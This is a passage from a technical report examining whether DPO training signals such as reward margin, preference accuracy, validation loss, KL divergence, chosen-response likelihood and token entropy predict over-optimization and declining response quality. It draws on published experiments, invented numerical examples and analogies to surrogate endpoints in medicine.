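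The rating and the outcome were poorly matched from the start, because the judge favored headlines that didn't withhold the point to attract clicks. The 183 experiments covered ten kinds of headline change, and the 9 to 27 experiments on each were too few to settle whether the rating works for any one kind. The result is a good example of a precise measurement that makes a poor surrogate, but it is little evidence of how often evaluations fail.

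### The same signals, opposite results

An example with invented figures shows another weakness of signals computed from preference pairs. A prompt has four possible responses, and raters compared two of them but never saw the other two.

| Response | Quality | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
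| Good, unseen | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Bad, unseen | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

Both trained models have moved 0.38 of the probability from the compared responses to the unseen ones. Model A puts most of it on the good one and model B on the bad one. For model A, the reverse KL divergence is

$$0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.30}+0.02\log\tfrac{0.02}{0.30}+0.70\log\tfrac{0.70}{0.20}+0.08\log\tfrac{0.08}{0.20}\approx 0.67$$

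nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For model B the last two terms swap places and the sum is the same.

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin (β = 0.1) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Chosen likelihood, relative | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean quality | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 78% | 28% |

Suppose two training recipes produced these models. Switching from one recipe to the other changes mean quality by 0.56 without changing the margin, the chosen likelihood or the KL divergence. Prentice's fourth criterion fails even for the three signals together, because quality still depends on the recipe when we know all three. The trial-level prediction fails too, because both recipes have the same effect on every signal compared with the reference model, but one raises quality by 0.29 and the other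 lowers it by 0.27.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) describes how researchers can merge several measurements into one index, optionally using flexible machine learning. Any index built from these three signals gives models A and B the same value, because the signals are identical for both models. Reward accuracy, ranking accuracy, validation loss and forward KL are also identical for the two models. Of the signals this report compares, only the win rate separates them, provided that the judge can recognize the better responses.

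*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) proposes a constraint that forces the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, so that they can't both fall. In the four-response example, a constraint that kept the compared pair's combined probability at 0.60 would leave 0.40 for the two unseen responses, and the model could still give all of it to the good one or all of it to the bad one. With the same margin as before, mean quality could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.81.

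The example proves that identical signals can accompany opposite results, but not that they often do. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), responses that were already likely before DPO are especially prone to gain the lost probability. If the reference model mostly writes good responses, this should make results like model A's more common than model B's, though only measurements on real runs can show by how much.

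### Where the analogy breaks down

Each training update changes the weights to lower the loss on the current pairs, which usually increases their margins, so the model is continually adjusted in ways that improve the surrogate. Nobody adjusts the treatment this way during a drug trial, but medicine has a milder version of the problem, because companies developed CETP inhibitors for their effect on cholesterol.

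Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when this kind of pressure does harm. In one example, true value is $x+y$, the proxy measures only $x$, and limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$, where $x$ and $y$ cannot be negative. Maximizing the proxy leads to $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is $x=y=3$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is $x=y=2$. Optimizing the same proxy can therefore improve a poor starting position and worsen a good one. By analogy, a margin that accompanied improvement in a poorly tuned model might accompany decline in a well-tuned one.

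This concern applies most directly to the margin, reward accuracy and training loss. DPO doesn't directly maximize KL divergence or chosen likelihood, but a developer who compares many runs and keeps the one with the best value of either one is also optimizing that signal, though less intensively.

A second difficulty is that quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from the reference. Here are five invented settings:

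| Distance from the reference model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 59% | 62% | 59% | 50% |

The correlation across all five settings is zero, even though distance determines the win rate exactly. A line fitted to only the three settings nearest the reference model has an $R^2$ of 0.92, but it predicts a win rate of 75% at a distance of 5, where the true rate is 50%. A signal can therefore be useful despite a low trial-level correlation, and a developer who relies on a high one may choose a setting past the peak. A curve would fit better, but researchers would need runs on both sides of the peak to fit it, and the peak can shift with the model and the data.

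Schultzberg simulated a similar bend, in which gains on the evaluation beyond two percentage points reduced the benefit to users. A release rule calibrated before the bend appeared was meant to keep the share of released changes that were harmful to at most 10%, but afterwards the share was 31%. No rule based on the evaluation alone could have brought it below 21%.

Checkpoints also make a dataset look larger than it is. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO checkpoints for the 6.9B model give 35 points on a plot but come from only seven runs. Neighboring checkpoints share almost all their training, so an unusual run contributes five unusual points. If researchers use one of the seven runs as the baseline for the other six, chance variation in that baseline shifts all six estimated effects by the same amount. This doesn't change the correlation, but it moves the fitted line and therefore the surrogate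 threshold effect.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) handles this problem sensibly. Its 90 paired continuations come from only three training runs, so it tests its predictions by leaving out one whole run at a time.

Findings from one training run may not carry over to another. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained tiny transformers on modular addition and tried to predict how checkpoints would respond to a temporary change in weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Fifteen measurements of the weights, internal representations and gradients helped predict which checkpoints in a run would respond more strongly than that run's average. Truong then used the measurements to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matches by 16%, but in 30%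 of control tests, shuffling the part of the measurements that ordinary statistics couldn't predict gave at least as large an improvement. The test may have missed a real effect, though, because it could reliably detect only a signal about eight times as strong as the one the measurements contained.

Training time can also create a false association between margins and quality, because margins tend to rise throughout a run while quality changes too. Li and colleagues checked for this in 90 language fine-tuning runs, using a version of their gradient signal that doesn't depend on size. Its average correlation with the accuracy gap within a run was 0.84. Removing a linear time trend from both reduced it to 0.77, a quadratic trend to 0.47, and a logarithmic trend to 0.44. Much of the original correlation therefore reflected smooth change over time. A signal with no correlation left after such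 a correction would be no more useful than a count of updates, which can't locate the peak.

Runs also progress at different speeds, which makes them harder to compare. After 100 updates, a run with a high learning rate may be past its peak while one with a low learning rate is still improving. A difference in their margins may only reflect that one run is further along.

### What researchers can do with runs but not with patients

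Researchers can control training runs far more closely than patients. They can start every run from identical weights, change one setting, assign seeds at random and repeat the comparison as often as their compute allows. They can save checkpoints and have people rate their responses months later. They can also keep training a model long after its responses start to get worse, whereas the researchers in CAST had to stop giving two drugs because patients were dying.

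Researchers can observe both of the potential outcomes that principal stratification has to infer. Truong copied each checkpoint and continued both copies with the same data in the same order, tripling the weight decay in one of them for 200 steps. Any difference between the copies came from that change. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint, with a different data order each time. Within runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the effect after 500 steps, and chance differences between continuations accounted for the other 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, so a single pair of copies is less informative for longer forecasts.

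Medical researchers can't randomize a surrogate, but researchers using IPO can come closer because they choose the target margin, which is the log-ratio difference at which the loss is lowest, and could assign different targets to different runs. But changing the target also changes the rest of the model's behavior, so the experiment wouldn't isolate the margin's effect on quality.

Some developers already run enough experiments to estimate a trial-level association. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One configuration improved the airline, retail and banking scores, while another reduced the banking score to 0.01. The configurations varied β, the learning rate and the number of training steps, so researchers would need to check whether the relationship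 between signal and quality is the same for all three kinds of change before pooling them.

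## Do reward margins, accuracy or validation loss predict the decline?

The reward margin, the two accuracies and the validation loss take the least compute to track during a run. All four come from the log-probabilities of fixed preference pairs. In ordinary language-model training, a lower loss usually goes with a better model, so it's natural to expect a model that separates the pairs better to write better responses too.

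### Accuracy and loss across runs

Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward accuracy against win rate for their Pythia summarization models. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and the weak positive correlation for IPO came from differences between model sizes. The results were similar for loss, which the researchers contrast with supervised pretraining and instruction tuning.

The result is more convincing for accuracy than for loss. The plots for each model size combine seven values of $\beta$, and the loss, unlike reward accuracy, changes scale with $\beta$. Combining them could therefore hide a real relationship between loss and the decline within each run.

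A correlation near zero can also hide a relationship that rises and then falls, as win rate does with distance in the earlier example of five settings. To distinguish this pattern from no relationship, researchers have to look at how far each model has moved.

### A correlation that changes sign

Chen and colleagues did this for ranking accuracy, which depends only on the trained model's own probabilities. They don't recommend it as a measure of quality, and its level is a poor guide to how good a model is. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common datasets. On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves only 4% of the time. On the AlpacaFarm pairs, three other chat models scored about as low as the 42% reported earlier for Zephyr-7B-DPO. At the median of the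 $\beta$ values they tried, a model that optimized the objective perfectly would have scored over 90%.

Part of the reason is that the loss can fall a long way before a ranking changes. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the pair's DPO loss satisfies

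$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

For the pair in the first section, with $c=6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.44 for the model to rank the pair correctly. If $c$ is 50, which a length difference of 25 tokens can easily produce, the loss has to fall below 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that.

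They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate at checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on the same model. GPT-4 judged 500 responses to prompts from the training set. Both measures rose early in training, while the weights were still close to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

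In a second experiment, the researchers varied how strongly the DPO loss depended on the reference model by multiplying the reference model's term by a factor between 0 and 2. They trained a model for each of nine values and compared the best checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate again rose together among models that had stayed close to the reference, but among models further from it, one rose as the other fell.

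This is weak evidence for a general rule, because both experiments used one 2.8B model and one dataset, and a win rate from 500 responses has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But a reversal would also explain why Rafailov and colleagues found almost no overall correlation, since a positive relationship before the peak and a negative one after it would largely cancel out.

### Why a change of sign is worse than a weak correlation

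Suppose a developer compares pairs of runs and always keeps the one with the higher signal. If signal and quality are jointly normal, the correlation between them determines how often this picks the better run:

| Signal | Correlation near the reference | Correlation far from it | Better run picked, near | Better run picked, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| Reversing | 0.8 | −0.8 | 80% | 20% |

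A developer who follows the weak signal picks the better run slightly more often than chance. The reversing signal is much better than the weak one near the reference model and much worse far from it. If half of the comparisons fell in each region, a developer who followed the reversing signal would pick the better run half the time.

In practice the result would probably be worse than that, because the comparisons don't divide evenly. Margins and accuracies tend to rise as the model moves away from the reference, so the runs with the highest values are mostly the ones that have moved furthest. A developer who looks for the highest value is therefore choosing among runs where higher values go with worse responses. Trying more settings adds to the problem, because it produces more extreme values.

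When a surrogate correlates weakly but positively with the outcome, medical researchers can calculate a surrogate threshold effect and require a large improvement in the surrogate before they trust it. This doesn't work after the correlation reverses, because a larger improvement then predicts more harm. The developer would need to know where the reversal happens, which can't be determined from the reward margin or accuracy.

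### A better loss and a worse model

The loss can be misleading even when the data are perfect. *Preference learning made easy* gives an example with one prompt, three possible responses and $\beta=1$. Raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer $a$ to $c$ 93% of the time. Each comparison uses a fresh response from the policy and one from the reference model, and the loss uses the exact preference probabilities, so outdated responses and noisy labels can't cause the problem.

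| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $a$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of $b$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Probability of $c$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.199 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.860 |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 51% | 78% |

The last two rows follow from the probabilities above them. The paper labels 0.51 and 0.78 as the losses and 0.54 and 0.67 as the win rates, but 0.51 and 0.78 are the win rates. Either way, policy 1 has the lower loss and policy 2 writes much better responses.

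Policy 2 has a high loss because of a mistake that hardly affects what it writes. It has made $b$ 500 times less likely but only halved the probability of $c$. Its implicit rewards therefore predict that raters prefer $c$ to $b$ 99.6% of the time, when in fact they prefer $b$. Only 10% of comparisons are between $b$ and $c$, but they contribute almost 40% of the loss. Policy 2 usually writes $a$, which matters most for its win rate.

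Policy 2's loss is higher than the reference model's, so a developer might dismiss it for that reason. In a second example from the same paper, both policies have a lower loss than the reference model. The policy with the lower loss of the two (0.59 against 0.64) has a win rate about a point lower and has moved slightly further from the reference, so its lower loss doesn't come from giving up quality to stay closer to the reference.

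These examples prove that the loss and the win rate can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens in real training. With fixed pairs, the two can also disagree because the loss doesn't depend on where the remaining probability goes, as in the earlier example with four responses.

The same paper also tested methods that optimize the win rate directly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For these methods, a lower training loss did go with a higher test win rate across their settings (p < 0.001).

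### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Validation loss gives developers a more obvious place to stop than the margin does, because it often falls and then rises. In Barla and colleagues' 2026 experiments with DPO on UltraFeedback, though, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a lower win rate than the best checkpoint, and higher validation losses generally went with better win rates.

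The first result is weaker evidence against the stopping rule than the second, which concerns the whole training curve. For the first result, the researchers identified the best checkpoint by its win rate, so any other checkpoint was bound to score lower on the same evaluation. With 805 prompts, a gap of a few points could also be chance.

Validation loss can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. Suppose a model gets 75% of held-out pairs right, and every pair has a margin of size $m$, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. The average DPO loss is

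$$0.75\log(1+e^{-m})+0.25\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 at $m\approx 1.1$. If further training increases the margins to 3, the loss rises to 0.80, which is worse than before training, although the model still gets the same pairs right. The loss rises only because the model has become too confident about its errors. Its responses may still be improving, which would fit the rise in win rates that Barla and colleagues saw over the first few epochs.

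In that case, stopping at the lowest validation loss would be too early. In the run by Chen and colleagues it would have been too late, since the win rate fell while the test loss was still falling. The two studies used different models, datasets and training methods, so they don't show which difference explains the opposite results. A developer can't correct the rule by always stopping a little before the minimum, or always a little after it.

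### Why implicit rewards generalize poorly

The margin is a difference between implicit rewards, so it is a good guide to quality only if those rewards are accurate for the text the model now writes. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which use one extra layer to convert the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

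They then worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. For an explicit model with fixed representations, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h,\; h_w-h_l\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the representation of the other response and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are those of the chosen and rejected ones. Representations largely reflect meaning, so a response that means the same as the chosen one gains reward even if it shares no words with it.

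The formula for implicit rewards compares representations token by token and multiplies each comparison by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. It is often negative when they differ but would fit in the same place, because next-token probabilities must sum to one. Making "glad" more likely can make "happy" less likely, so training on a chosen response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

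To test this, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from four base models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the rewards of paraphrases in the wrong direction.

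This was an extreme test, with only four handwritten responses of each kind. The researchers also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit rewards were generally more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated ones. On math and code, which were new topics for these models, implicit rewards did as well or better. Implicit rewards therefore depend more on exact wording than explicit rewards do.

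The held-out pairs used to measure reward accuracy usually come from the same sources as the training pairs. The model's own responses may be worded quite differently, especially once training has moved it far from the reference model. Accuracy on the held-out pairs can then overstate how well the implicit reward ranks the responses that users will see.

A model can rank responses accurately and still fail to generate good ones. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no valid routes. They also prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct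 responses by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.4, that limit is a factor of 55, so a model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct response would end with at most about a one-in-18-million chance.

### How much of the implicit reward is length?

Length is a superficial feature that researchers can measure easily. For each Pythia model and checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries $y$ for held-out prompts and fitted

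$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\hat\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. The left side is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. If the $R^2$ of this regression is high, most of the variation in the implicit reward goes with length, whatever else the model may have learned about good summaries.

$R^2$ was much higher for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and it was higher at every model size when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data.

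This $R^2$ would work as a warning sign across model sizes, where a higher value goes with more over-optimization, since the 1B model declined fastest. It would fail across KL budgets because the relationship reverses, with the tightly constrained runs depending most on length and declining least.

Correcting for length doesn't make the margin a reliable predictor either. The length correction described earlier didn't stop the 2.8B model from over-optimizing and may have made the problem worse. The corrected model had a higher length-adjusted win rate than the standard model, but a lower ordinary win rate at small KL budgets.

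### Would an explicit reward model's accuracy be a better guide?

The accuracy of explicit rewards might be a more promising signal if they generalize better. *Preference learning made easy* includes a relevant RLHF experiment. The researchers labeled two datasets with a judge model and trained reward models that agreed with it on 81% and 83% of pairs. They then trained Pythia-2.8B with either those reward models or the judge. The judge counted as perfectly accurate because it also determined the final win rates.

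The perfect judge produced a lower win rate than the reward model in all eight comparisons, across two datasets and four values of $\beta$. On Anthropic's dialogue data at $\beta=0.1$, the win rate was 50% with the judge and 69% with the reward model. The researchers concluded that success at optimization mattered more than the accuracy of the preference estimates.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the judge, because the reward model scored each response directly, while the judge compared it with one randomly sampled response from the original model, which adds noise to training. Better reward models did help in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. An accurate reward model probably helps when optimization works well, but accuracy alone doesn't predict the result. The final win rates in the RLHF test also don't show when a decline began.

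### Choosing the checkpoint with the largest margin

Some researchers use the margin to choose checkpoints. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, trained small SmolLM2 models with an online version of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote 128 responses, and a separate model sorted them into 64 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, for the next updates. Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint with the largest margin.

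Cha and Cho wanted to stop training before mode collapse, in which a model writes the same few high-scoring responses over and over. The margin widened for most of the run and then dropped sharply. By then the chosen and rejected responses had become almost identical, so the model could no longer tell them apart, and its accuracy on new pairs collapsed too.

The argument makes sense for fresh pairs but not for fixed ones. In ordinary DPO, the two responses in each pair stay just as different however repetitive the model becomes, so its margin on them can keep growing through a collapse. The fresh-pair rule also detects only a loss of variety, so a model that wrote many different bad responses could still have a large margin. And the rule requires a labeler for new responses at every round, which the developer could use to measure a win rate instead.

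Cha and Cho used their rule to choose checkpoints for a comparison of two training pipelines. They didn't compare the rule with other ways of choosing a checkpoint, so their results don't show that the checkpoint with the largest margin is the best.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, propose a way to divide the credit for an aligned model among its sources of preference data. One measure of quality they suggest is accuracy on held-out pairs, or how often the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Given the results above, a source could earn credit on that measure without improving the model's responses. They also suggest reward-model scores, which they use to value real datasets.

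### Do these signals meet the medical standards?

All four signals meet Prentice's first criterion, because changing $\beta$ or training for longer changes them. They meet the third, which requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, less consistently. The relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate reversed between early and late training, and Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the outcome and either reward accuracy or loss. The fourth criterion requires the signal to capture the whole effect of a change in training. The earlier four-response example shows that all four signals can fail this criterion at once, and the experiments provide no evidence that real training avoids the problem.

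None of these studies estimated a trial-level association in the medical sense, but the Pythia runs allow a rough calculation for reward accuracy. Each loss has seven finished runs at each model size. With seven runs, a true correlation as high as 0.75 would be consistent with an observed correlation of zero at one size. Averaging over the three sizes lowers that limit to about 0.5, below the 0.7 that IQWiG uses to reject a surrogate. Adding the intermediate checkpoints wouldn't tighten the estimate much, because checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

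On that evidence, reward accuracy isn't a valid surrogate for choosing $\beta$ in DPO or SLiC, at least for models and data like these. This is less certain for other interventions, such as changing the data or the learning rate, because the Pythia experiments held both fixed. It is also less certain for newer models, because the accuracy results date from 2024 and come from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Only the finding about validation loss is supported by the larger models that Barla and colleagues trained in 2026.

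## Does a falling likelihood of chosen responses predict the decline?

Many developers track the likelihood of the chosen response as well as the margin. They want the model to write similar answers, so a drop in likelihood suggests that training is doing harm. The evidence that a drop predicts worse responses is mixed. In summarization and chat, responses often improve while the likelihood falls, but in tool use, math and safety training, drops have coincided with serious failures.

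### How a training step can lower the chosen response

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$. With step size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=\eta\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)=\eta\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

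Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. To first order, a training step of $\eta(g_w-g_l)$ changes the margin between them by $\eta\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. With $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, for example, the chosen log-probability falls by $\eta$ and the rejected one falls by $3\eta$, so the margin grows by $2\eta$.

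The likelihood of the chosen response falls easily when the two responses are similar, because lowering the likelihood of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) used pairs of correct and incorrect tool calls that often differed only in the value of one parameter. During DPO training, the log-probabilities of both the correct and incorrect calls fell.

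*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another cause, the squeezing effect. Suppose three possible responses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a gradient step of size 1 on the model's raw scores penalizes only the last one. The probabilities become about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second response loses about 40% of its probability even though the step didn't target it, because the most likely response gains what the other two lose. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it usually is late in a DPO run.

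Recent experiments also show the fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. *ACPO* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, found that the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell steadily. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that average chosen likelihood fell on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### Why the fall may only mean that the model has moved

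The forward-KL argument mentioned in the first section comes from *From r to Q* (2024). If the developer has fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\parallel\pi_\theta).$$

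The right-hand side is negative for any model that differs from the reference, whether its responses have become better or worse.

The forward-KL argument relies on the approximation that chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, and it fails when they are the better half. For example, suppose a reference model writes a good response half the time and a bad one half the time, and training raises the good one's share to 90%. The average log-probability of the reference model's samples falls by 0.51, even though the model has improved. But if the dataset always marks the good response as chosen, the log-probability of chosen responses rises by 0.59.

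The experiments in *From r to Q* suggest that fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO contributes to the fall in their likelihood. With that step, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined during DPO. Without it, the average implicit reward had little trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. Prior fine-tuning isn't the only cause, though, because Razin and colleagues also saw the chosen likelihood fall in their one-token experiments when they skipped it.

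Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found another reason why chosen responses can lose probability, which lies in the objective. Let $t$ be the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Each response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the reverse KL penalty. Summed over all possible responses, the penalty is lowest when every $t$ is 1. But the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset, and $t\log t$ on its own is lowest at $t=1/e\approx 0.37$. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as theirs, the optimum of that objective gives every dataset response, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with such a drop, but this doesn't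 prove that training produces one.

### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the falling likelihood of chosen responses hurts quality in the Pythia summarization runs described earlier. They plotted win rate against the square root of the average drop in chosen log-probability on held-out data. This average drop approximates the forward KL. As likelihood fell, win rate first rose and then declined.

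They conclude that falling likelihood isn't necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The plots support the first claim better than the second. Once a model has been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, nearly any change lowers their likelihood, so the likelihood would have fallen with any improvement. The plots don't rule out that a different loss, one that held the likelihood steady, could have improved the summaries as much.

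Later in 2024, Shi, Land and colleagues found a similar curve in larger models (*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, with six settings for each. To measure quality, they used a private reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 varied prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other chat models. They measured chosen likelihood as the average log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's value.

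A quadratic curve fit the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability better than a straight line. Its typical error was 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model, so it left 43% and 45% less variance unexplained. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but the extra parameter alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large. The curve was fit to checkpoints pooled from different losses and settings, so it doesn't show where the peak is in any single run.

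The best checkpoints were often in the middle of the range for both chosen and rejected likelihood, and weren't those with the highest chosen and lowest rejected likelihood. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods coincided with a declining win probability after about 1,000 steps. Response length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with chosen likelihood was only −0.11 at 7B and 0.20 at 35B, and neither was statistically significant.

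Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to more varied wording. Models with lower chosen likelihood varied their wording more across prompts, and up to a point this went with better answers to new prompts. But when the same models were tested on factual questions from two trivia datasets, higher chosen likelihood went with better answers throughout.

### Does holding the likelihood up prevent the decline?

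A correlation can't show whether the fall itself affects quality. Changing chosen likelihood directly is a better test, and developers do this when they add a term to the loss that rewards high chosen likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron were both trained with such a term. Shi and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ at each of three values of $\beta$. The term had little effect on response quality when it barely changed chosen likelihood. When it did raise the likelihood, quality didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

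The experiment is evidence against chosen likelihood being a good surrogate with a positive slope, because raising it would then have improved quality. It is weaker evidence that the added term affects quality through chosen likelihood. A term too weak to change the likelihood may be too weak to change anything else, and the term also trains the model to imitate the dataset's responses, which could affect quality in other ways.

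Pipano and colleagues changed the loss more fundamentally with SquaredPO, which divides $\beta$ by the ratio $t$ for each response, so the effective $\beta$ grows when a response becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare 512 summaries with the original model's. They also tested χPO, another method designed to prevent over-optimization.

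| Win rate against the original model | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| After 2 epochs | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| After 4 epochs | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Chosen likelihood fell much further under DPO than under SquaredPO, so a smaller fall went with a smaller decline. But SquaredPO never beat the original model by more than about one point, and a method that left the model almost unchanged would also score close to 50% at every epoch. SquaredPO does restrain change very strongly, since it multiplies $\beta$ by about 22,000 for a response whose log-probability has dropped by 10. The result shows that SquaredPO prevents harm on this task, but it doesn't show that keeping the likelihood up produces better summaries.

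The DPO runs also show why chosen likelihood is hard to use as a stopping signal. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Like the margin, their likelihood had no turning point to show when quality peaked.

### Two warning signs that do turn

Shi and colleagues looked for signals that change direction near the peak. They proposed two, both computed from the ten tokens the model considers most likely to come next. One is the entropy of the probabilities of those tokens,

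$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is high when the probabilities are even and low when one token dominates. The other is the total probability of the ten tokens.

Entropy can rise and then fall as the token from the chosen response loses probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the chosen one starts with a probability of 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As its probability drops, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls back to 0.47 bits when the other token reaches 0.9. A rise followed by a fall can therefore mean that other tokens have become more likely than those in the chosen responses.

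In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and its turning points often coincided with those of win probability, which is an advantage over chosen likelihood and the margin. However, the tokens that overtake others aren't necessarily worse. If "yes" replaces "Yes", entropy rises and falls in the same way with no loss of quality.

The hinge-loss runs were an exception because their responses also got worse, but their entropy kept rising. A developer waiting for entropy to fall would have missed the decline. Instead, the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the model was more likely to pick improbable tokens. This can cause errors such as switching languages partway through an answer.

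If either sign counts as a warning, it is easier to match a decline to a sign after the fact, but false alarms are also more likely. Shi and colleagues call the signs reliable and report similar patterns in other combinations of model and dataset. They suggest stopping training once entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't specify the threshold or test it by stopping new runs. Without such a test, we don't know how often the signs would appear too late or with no decline following.

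### When the lost probability goes to harmful responses

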